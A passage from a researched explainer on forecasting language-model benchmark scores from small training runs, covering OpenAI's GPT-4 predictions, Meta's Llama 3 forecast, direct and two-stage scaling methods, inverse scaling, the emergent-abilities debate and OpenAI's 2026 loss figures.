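Another outside researcher had been extrapolating benchmark scores since 2020, by fitting S-shaped curves to the results of earlier models. The curves related each score to a model's estimated loss above the floor. After GPT-4's release, the researcher used an estimate of its compute to place it on curves fitted to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original analysis:

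| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 96.3% | Better |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 95.3% | As expected |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 87.5% | Worse |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | Worse |

On average, GPT-4's scores were on the trend. The researcher had expected it to do slightly better, because better algorithms and fine-tuning should have given it an advantage over older models with the same compute. This was more a backtest than a forecast, because GPT-4's scores were already public. Earlier models had also scored about 85% on three of the four benchmarks, which left little room for a large error.

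Neither outsider came close to the precision that OpenAI claimed, and neither had access to the company's small training runs. Their results suggest that GPT-4's overall performance was roughly predictable from public trends, so a roughly correct forecast by OpenAI would not have been remarkable. The February forecast was public before the release and included a number, so anyone can check that it missed by about 7 points. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how far off the company's own forecasts were.

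### What became of the plan to register predictions

In 2023, OpenAI planned to register predictions before large training runs and hoped other developers would do the same. For outsiders to check the predictions, OpenAI would have had to record a number for each of several tests before a run began, then publish each prediction beside the result.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, would have been a natural occasion to publish capability forecasts. It was the company's largest model at the time, and OpenAI had built it mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage for which the GPT-4 forecasts had worked. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports the model's results on cybersecurity, biology and persuasion beside those of earlier models, but it gives no forecasts. For example, the model solved 53% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges and 2% of the professional-level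 ones, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had expected this. The company wrote that it was still exploring the model's capabilities.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun testing for dangerous capabilities throughout training. These tests measure the model itself rather than extrapolating, and they can reveal an ability before the run ends. But they give much less warning than a forecast, because by the time of a test the developer has committed to the run and the model may already have the ability.

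Loss on the internal codebase remained important within OpenAI. In the discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, an OpenAI speaker said that staff joke "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code). OpenAI may well have continued to forecast this loss privately.

The pattern was similar when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model's scores with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and of competitors' models. The safety overview in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons show how much the model improved, but not whether its developers predicted the improvement.

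An early forecast would have been most valuable for a capability like Astra's ability to attack computer systems. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company reached this judgement. OpenAI first concluded that Astra might meet the threshold, then tested the model for more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because its training data might have included some of them, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack.

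OpenAI's explanation does not mention a prediction from smaller runs. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and a reliable forecast before training might have let it start that work sooner. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it.

OpenAI made a public prediction about future capabilities in its November 2026 essay on loss. Pachocki wrote that "further transformative capabilities" should be expected once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He added that he did not know what they would be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them yet. The prediction has a date and a range of losses but no task or score, so almost any impressive new ability could count as a success. A more testable prediction would be, for example, that a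 model with a loss of 0.70 will solve 60% of the problems in a named benchmark.

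## Forecasting other test scores from small runs

OpenAI published forecasts of GPT-4's loss and its performance on part of one coding benchmark. Developers may also want to predict other downstream scores, which measure performance on tasks rather than loss, such as how well a model will answer science questions or solve mathematics problems. Researchers have tried two main ways to predict these scores from small runs.

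One method is to predict a loss from training compute, then predict the score from that loss. The loss can be the average on ordinary text or the loss on the benchmark's correct answers alone. The other method is to fit a single curve from compute directly to the score, as OpenAI did with its pass rates.

The two-stage method uses the fact that loss improves steadily even in models too weak to beat guessing. But it needs two fitted curves, and an error in the first carries over into the second.

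### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Meta used the two-stage method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows the result for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

Meta's engineers first trained small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP of compute. For each amount of compute, they trained several sizes and used the parabola method described earlier to find the best one. They also used these runs to choose the size of the large model. The trend pointed to 402 billion parameters, and Meta settled on 405 billion.

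For the first stage of the forecast, the engineers took the best model at each compute budget and calculated its penalty on the correct answers to the ARC-Challenge questions. They then fitted a straight line relating a normalised version of this penalty to training compute.

For the second stage, they fitted an S-shaped curve from the penalty to the share of questions answered correctly, using both the small runs and Meta's older Llama 2 models. The Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer, but they were trained with more compute than the small runs, so they provided data on the score at lower penalties.

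The table uses invented numbers to show how the two stages work together. The penalty falls by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in compute, and the score rises towards 100% from 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Penalty on the correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 29% |
| 10²¹ | 1.1 | 34% |
| 10²² | 1.0 | 45% |
| 10²³ | 0.9 | 63% |
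| 10²⁴ | 0.8 | 80% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.7 | 91% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.6 | 96% |

Training runs of up to 10²² FLOPs show only the lower part of the S-curve, so a forecaster can't tell from them where it will level off. Results from older, larger models can fill in the rest of the curve, provided that a given penalty corresponds to the same score in both model families.

Meta called the forecast quite accurate, saying it only slightly underestimated the large model's score. It described the extrapolation as covering four orders of magnitude. The large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the biggest small runs, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is still a longer extrapolation than in OpenAI's coding forecast.

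That distance applies only to the first stage. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. The second stage therefore had data from a model trained with about 1/45 of the target's compute.

ARC-Challenge also made forecasting easier, because GPT-4 had already come close to a perfect score, and errors in the penalty change the forecast less near the maximum score. In the invented example, a predicted penalty that is 0.05 too high makes the forecast 9 points too low at 10²³ FLOP but only 2 points too low at 10²⁶ FLOP.

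Meta published this forecast for one benchmark, showing it on a plot without stating the size of the error in the text. It wrote that the method can predict the score before training begins, but did not say that it had recorded a prediction before training. The result is good evidence that the method can work from runs much smaller than the final one. It has the same weaknesses as OpenAI's result, since each covers one model and one published benchmark and had no outside observer.

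### Going straight from compute to the score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good. Working at Apple, they fitted the formula

−log(Q) = A/C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. The shape is the same as in OpenAI's pass-rate formula, but Q is the ordinary benchmark score.

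The formula implies that a model with almost no training scores zero, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests because guessing earns some marks. The researchers therefore rescaled those scores:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

If guessing gives 25% and a model scores 40%, Q′ is 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. The guessing score for each test was the average score of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

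The full study included 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main test, the team used 20 tokens per parameter and transferred the learning rate between model sizes with a simplified form of μP. They fitted the curves to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

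| Benchmark | Type of task | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | | 2.0 |

A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simpler one was only slightly better overall.

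Krajewski and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the two-stage route. The average error was 1.5 points for the direct formula, 4.4 for two stages with a straight line from penalty to score, and 4.7 for two stages with an S-curve. (The direct formula's average differs from the 2.0 above, so the comparison may have covered different benchmarks.) The researchers attribute the gap to compounding errors. On ARC-Challenge, the two-stage S-curve fit the small runs better than the flexible direct formula, but its forecast was worse.

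This doesn't show that Meta chose the wrong route. The Apple team fitted every method to runs below the same compute limit, so its two-stage forecasts lacked the data on the upper part of the curve that Meta got from the Llama 2 models. The extrapolation distances also differ greatly. Extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 is useful for choosing between training recipes, but it doesn't establish whether the direct formula would hold over a factor of 3,800.

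Forecasting scores directly is also easier for tasks where the model writes its own answer, because it requires only the scores and not a loss that tracks success.

The method needs models that have begun to make progress on a test. The researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing because those results were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied by task. The training data matter too. When the team trained another series of models only on web text from C4, the formula still worked on eight tests, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, so there was no trend to fit.

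### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

To mark a multiple-choice question, software usually calculates the probability that the model gives to the text of each option, and counts the question as right if the correct option has the highest probability. The result therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too, which a forecast of the loss on the correct answers doesn't directly predict.

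Suppose that three models of increasing size answer the same question, where A is correct:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Probability of B | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Probability of D | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on A | 3.91 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| A's share of the four options | 40% | 33% | 55% |
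| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

The probabilities in each column add up to less than 1 because the model could also have continued with other text. The penalty on A falls steadily, as a scaling law would predict, but the medium model gets the question wrong because it learned that B is plausible faster than it learned that A is correct. A forecast of the first row alone would give no reason to expect this error.

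*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures how much predictability is lost at each step of this calculation, using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, it correlates training compute with the model's result. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a better result.

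About 90% of ARC-Challenge questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Only about 40% did after the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the options, as in the row for A's share. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit according to how close the probabilities are to the correct answer, did not restore them, because it also depends on the wrong options.

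A model always answers correctly if the correct option has more than half of the total probability for the listed options. Below half, the result depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. For example, if the correct option on a four-option question has 40%, the model is right if the other three have 20% each and wrong if one of them has 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so one possible remedy is to fit a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. But at any given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

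They also argue that these fluctuations do not simply cancel out over a whole benchmark. If the correct option had a 40% share on all of 100 questions, the score could be anything from 0 to 100, depending on the other options. But the Apple team predicted ARC-Challenge scores to within a point, so averaging over many questions must remove much of the irregularity, at least when the models follow one recipe and the extrapolation is short. A correlation for a single question shows how hard that question is to predict, not how hard the total score is to predict.

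The risk in a two-stage forecast like Meta's lies in the second stage, where an S-curve converts the right option's probability into a score. That one curve has to account for all the wrong options, so it works only if the relation between probability and score stays the same in the new model. A change in the training data could alter that relation, for example by teaching the model a common misconception along with the correct answer.

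### How often forecasts succeed

Gadre and colleagues, whose loss forecasts for over-trained models appeared earlier, also predicted scores by the two-stage route. They related the average error rate over a group of tasks to the loss on ordinary text:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. The researchers predicted the loss of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from its compute, then put that loss into this formula. The forecast for the average over 17 tasks was within 1 percentage point of the result and used runs that together took 20 times less compute than the target.

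Forecasting the scores took about eleven times as much compute as forecasting the loss. The loss formula needed five small runs, and the error-rate formula needed those five plus a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested a similar method on 36 models from many developers, with 11 architectures and a compute range of five orders of magnitude. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and data, fitted S-curves from loss to score without the strongest models, and then checked how well the curves predicted those models' scores. For overall scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, the average error was 6 percentage points when they extrapolated over one order of magnitude, and it grew as they extrapolated further.

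Individual BIG-Bench tasks were less predictable. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger errors, particularly tasks scored by multiple choice. The forecasts still beat a simple baseline that used each task's average score. Epoch AI also found that the forecasts needed data from models that had already made some progress, because scores from weak models alone are little help in predicting a steep rise.

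Observational scaling laws are fitted to existing public models, which avoids the cost of small training runs. They are based on the assumption that a few underlying abilities explain most differences between models' scores, and they use scores on simple benchmarks to predict scores on harder tasks. One such law, fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5, predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. These laws help show which abilities are correlated, but a developer that wants a forecast before training must still estimate the new model's scores on the simple benchmarks.

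Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the results that Gadre's team had published. They checked whether performance on each of the 46 tasks in that dataset followed a simple trend as the loss fell. It did in 18 tasks, or 39%. In the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

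| Study | What it examined | Target compute compared with the fitted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times the largest | Slightly too low |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks, separately | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 20 times all runs combined | Within 1 point |
| Epoch AI | Overall MMLU and BIG-Bench scores | 10 times | Average error of 6 points |
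| Lourie, Hu and Cho | 46 tasks, separately | No forecast; checked the trends | 18 tasks followed a simple trend |

### Averages and the choice of tasks

Gadre's team and Lourie's team reached seemingly opposite conclusions from the same collection of training runs, largely because they asked different questions. An average is easier to forecast than its parts because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for 17 tasks were each off by about 4 points, independently of one another, their average would typically be off by 4/√17, or about 1 point. Gadre's result is therefore compatible with fairly poor forecasts for individual tasks, and Gadre's team noted that single tasks can be hard to predict.

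The errors cancel only if they are independent. If every task improves faster than expected, perhaps because the large model's training data were better, all the forecasts will be too low and so will their average. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's errors were around 6 points even for overall scores, since the models it studied came from developers with different data and methods.

The choice of tasks also matters. Gadre's team kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. This removed 29 of the 46 tasks, including MMLU, where the models scored close to chance. The rule was fair in one respect, because it depended on small models' results and a developer could apply it before an expensive run.

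However, Lourie's team counted all 46 tasks, so those on which small models showed no progress could count as failures. The average over Gadre's 17 tasks was predictable even though at least one of them, a test of everyday reasoning called CommonsenseQA, was not. In the analysis by Lourie's team, its scores rose and fell as the loss improved.

Each way of counting suits a different purpose. A developer who wants a general check on training can choose benchmarks that small models already do well enough on. Someone worried about a particular dangerous ability can't substitute a more predictable one, so the success rate of forecasts for individual, unselected tasks is more relevant.

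The 39% comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. It should not be read as the success rate for today's largest models, because a task with no trend among smaller models might have a clear one at a larger scale. Lourie and colleagues found an example of how the range of models can mislead. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a second group's results showed no trend, but Gadre's results, which covered a wider range of losses, did. On CommonsenseQA, only the second group's results showed a clean trend. The groups also used different model architectures and presented the questions differently, and Gadre's team gave fewer answer choices for CommonsenseQA.

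Even the text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. Lourie's team compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another open dataset, using a reading test called CoQA. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached better scores sooner. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did. A forecast of loss on OpenAI's codebase therefore can't be turned into a forecast of, say, reading test scores unless someone has checked how the two are related in models trained on the same data.

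### Forecasts that learn from other training runs

A simple formula cannot describe tasks whose scores improve, stall and then get worse, so Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts. It learned from 144 open training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and from their scores on 66 tasks. The network uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run, and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, to predict the scores for the remaining 80%.

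The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves that predict score from loss, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. The tests included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a pure Transformer. The network also gave a range for each forecast. These ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%, so the stated uncertainty was about right. None of the forecasts by OpenAI, Meta or the Apple team came with a range tested in this way.

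When the researchers removed the token probabilities, the network kept about 90% of its advantage over the S-curves, so most of the benefit came from learning how scores develop over time. Part of it probably came from seeing the new run's early scores, which the S-curves did not use.

Unlike OpenAI's method, this one needs the first fifth of the run, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. When the researchers used it to predict which of two runs would finish with the better score, it was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves.

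The 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments* suggests not forecasting scores when the aim is only to improve a model. Lourie and colleagues rely on a pattern other researchers had found: models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their sizes or architectures differ. They checked this for two Transformer designs on several easy tasks, including the easier half of ARC, and all the models followed a common trend. If the pattern holds, the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the corresponding abilities, and researchers don't have to know in advance what those abilities are.

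This pattern is less useful for predicting a score that no model has yet reached. A developer may know that two models with a loss of 2.0 will perform alike, but if no one has trained such a model, that isn't enough to predict how well either will do. The pattern also breaks when the training data change, so it is little help in choosing between datasets. Even for loss, the researchers found that their small-scale laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude, but independent estimates diverged beyond that.

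### Scores after post-training

Most of these studies tested models straight after pretraining, but the models people use have had further training, which can change their scores considerably. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how high a model can score after this post-training, given its pretraining compute. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated roughly 2,000 more.

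For each of six benchmarks, researchers fitted an S-curve of score against compute, intending 98% of models to score at or below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gave an attainable score of 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems from MATH. These scores reflect the best post-training, so a typical model with the same compute would score lower.

The researchers fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, using periods up to March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient on its own, because a curve set far too high would also be off by only 2 points. But a second measure, which penalises curves that are too high or too low, was also stable. On the MATH problems, newer models exceeded the old curve more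 often than intended, because developers had learned to get more mathematical ability from the same pretraining compute.

This forecast extended to a later period but not to larger budgets, because the tests covered only amounts of compute found in both periods. It still shows why a forecast from small pretraining runs may miss the score of a finished product. Pretrained models came close to the best scores after post-training on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but fell far below them on MATH and IFEval.

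Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, accounts for much of that later improvement and now takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues tested whether its results can be forecast too in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They fitted S-curves to the pass rate on held-out problems as training continued. One constant in each curve sets the ceiling, and others set how quickly the model approaches it. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

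That is an extrapolation by a factor of two within a single run, far less than OpenAI and Meta extrapolated in pretraining. The study also found that some methods that performed better with little compute leveled off lower and fell behind later. A developer comparing reinforcement-learning methods in short runs therefore needs to estimate where each curve will level off, which is the hardest part of the curve to estimate from short runs.

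## Lower loss and the appearance of new abilities

In the same part of the 2023 report where it announced its forecasts, OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them.

### Hindsight Neglect

The test asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Each question gives the odds, the stakes and the outcome, but the correct answer depends only on the odds and the stakes. Here is a question of the same kind, with invented numbers:

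*Anna can play a game with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. She plays and wins $20. Did she make the right decision?*

A player loses $88 on average (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $20), so the correct answer is no, but a model that judges the decision by its result answers yes.

The prompt encourages this mistake. Before the question, the model reads ten solved examples in which people who take bad bets lose and people who take good bets win. All ten answers are correct, but they fit two rules: judge a bet by its expected value, or check whether the person ended up with more money. The two rules give different answers only on the final question, where a bad bet wins or a good one loses.

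OpenAI plotted the accuracy of ada, babbage and curie, three small models that it offered to developers, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy fell with size until GPT-3.5 was well below the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4 answered practically every question correctly. Anyone extending the trend from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to score below 50% too.

A score far below 50% is a sign that a model has learned something, because a model that guessed at random would be right half the time. The larger of the early models could spot patterns well enough to infer a rule from the examples, but it was the wrong rule.

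A forecast based on small runs would probably have been badly wrong about GPT-4's performance on this task, but OpenAI did not publish one.

### Tasks that get worse before they get better

Hindsight Neglect came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe the eleven winning tasks and suggest four causes, including misleading examples, as in Hindsight Neglect, and memorisation. In one memorisation task, the model has to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models have memorised the saying better, so they are more likely to write "fonder".

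In the other two groups, models copy undesirable patterns from their training data, or solve an easier task that resembles the one in the prompt.

Some of these trends reversed at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as the largest model in the contest. Performance still fell with scale on four tasks. On six, including Hindsight Neglect, it fell and then recovered, and on the remaining one it improved with scale.

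They suggest that such a task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and only the largest models ignore the distractor and do the intended task. The table applies this idea to Hindsight Neglect with invented numbers. It assumes that a model that uses neither rule answers at random, and that a model able to use both uses expected value.

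| Model | Has learned the outcome rule | Has learned to use expected value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Large | 80% | 10% | 19% |
| Largest | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Accuracy falls over most of the range even though neither underlying ability gets worse at any step. A forecaster who had only the first three models could not tell whether or where accuracy would begin to recover.

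Wei's team published its first results in November 2022, after GPT-4 had finished training but before its release. The results showed forecasters that a downward trend could reverse, but not which of the four remaining trends would reverse next. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that scaling trends are a less reliable guide to larger models than researchers had thought.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

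Before OpenAI distinguished predictable loss from hard-to-predict capabilities, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had made that distinction the subject of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). One of their examples was GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. Training compute rose about 13-fold between the last two. With the exponent that Henighan and colleagues list for the GPT-3 family, the loss would have fallen by about 12%, and an improvement of that size in predicting text does not suggest that a model is about to learn addition.

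Ganguli and colleagues argued that the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities is a problem for policy as well as science. Companies can justify spending more on larger models because loss falls reliably and lower loss generally makes models more useful. But they cannot list those models' abilities in advance, including harmful ones, and may discover them only after release.

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, trained with roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better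 than chance. PaLM beat chance only in its largest version, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Techniques for using models could also be emergent. Chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began to help with mathematics problems only in models trained with around 10²³ FLOP.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as the model grows. If only a completely correct answer counts, the five probabilities are multiplied together, so the score rises sharply, from 3% to 17% to 59%.

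They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how many edits would turn the model's answer into the correct one, instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero were occasionally right. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, the large collection of tasks mentioned earlier, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. Finally, they made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

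OpenAI's coding forecast was an early success for this idea, because averaging the logarithms of the pass rates showed progress that ordinary scores would have hidden.

### What a better metric does not explain

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did not rule out language models gaining an ability suddenly, and their argument leaves a forecaster with several problems.

The harsh metric is often the one that matters. A program that attacks a computer system usually fails if one step is wrong, so someone worried about such attacks needs to know how often the whole program works. A forecast of per-step accuracy has to be very accurate to predict that. If a task has 50 steps and the forecaster predicts that the model will get each one right 98% of the time, the expected success rate is 36%. If the true per-step figure is 99%, the success rate is 61%.

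A smoother metric would not have made a forecast of Hindsight Neglect accurate either. The Inverse Scaling Prize scored tasks mainly with smooth measures based on the probabilities of the answers, and performance got worse on those measures too, because the early models became more confident in the wrong answer as they grew.

There is also evidence that some thresholds remain under smooth metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, at the same pretraining loss. On MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The MMLU threshold remained under metrics that give partial credit. A forecaster could use such a threshold for later models trained on the same data, but only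 after someone has trained a model past it.

Researchers also found the smooth metrics after they knew which abilities to look for. They could rescore GPT-3's addition because they had a set of addition problems and a large model that could solve them. If nobody has thought of an ability, there is no test for it, and small models' gradual progress on it goes unmeasured.

### OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5

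In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models (pretrained but not yet post-trained) from GPT-3.5 onwards. Jakub Pachocki's accompanying essay links several of these losses to abilities that appeared at the time. The third column below converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives the correct token. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) does in explaining the chart.

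| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |

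Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes code a poor guide to their general abilities. On older datasets, he describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and says GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

He stressed that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve important ones. The change surprised the staff even though they had a test, earlier results and a loss figure for each model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said more bluntly in a comment that thezvi quotes that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the chart each capability would appear.

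The table shows which abilities accompanied each loss, but not whether the loss produced them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but doubts how much of the improvement the loss explains. Everything about these models was improving over time, including their post-training, so the loss would have fallen as their abilities grew even if something else had contributed most of the gain. One way to separate the effect of loss from that of post-training would be to give the same post-training to base models with different losses and compare their results.

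Loss fell unevenly between GPT-4 and the newest models. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2 came nearly three years after GPT-4, but its loss was hardly lower, and GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and loss had dropped sharply by GPT-6.2, followed by another drop with an unreleased internal model. Microsoft's comparison with its own MAI-2 Base suggests that the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol had a loss of roughly 0.82.

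METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. At the earlier rate, the total fall over the whole period before February 2026 was 0.07 or 0.08, roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The first line therefore mostly averages one early drop with a long stretch of little change.

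The rates also depend on release dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after its training ended, and a shorter gap for later models would make progress look faster than it was.

Loss can start to fall faster without AI having sped up its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information explains most of the change. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with more computing capacity than before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent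 models.

None of this tests the kind of forecast OpenAI made for GPT-4, because the chart plots loss against time and a scaling law predicts loss from compute. Raschka wrote that he would still love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. With that plot, outsiders could check whether the later models lie on one curve or better methods moved them below it. Without it, a flat stretch could mean either that OpenAI's research had stalled or that the company was using its improvements to reach the same loss with smaller, cheaper models.

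The size of the improvement is also uncertain because nobody knows the floor. Pachocki writes that OpenAI does not know the inherent entropy of its evaluation data, although its 2023 formula included a floor. This fits the earlier finding that a curve can forecast a large model's loss well but estimate the floor poorly. The loss fell by 16% from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. The part of the loss above the floor fell by 25% if the floor is 0.3, or by 48% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects progress on this measure to look slower as losses approach the floor, while each small gain will mean a larger improvement in ability.

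### Whether the figures are comparable

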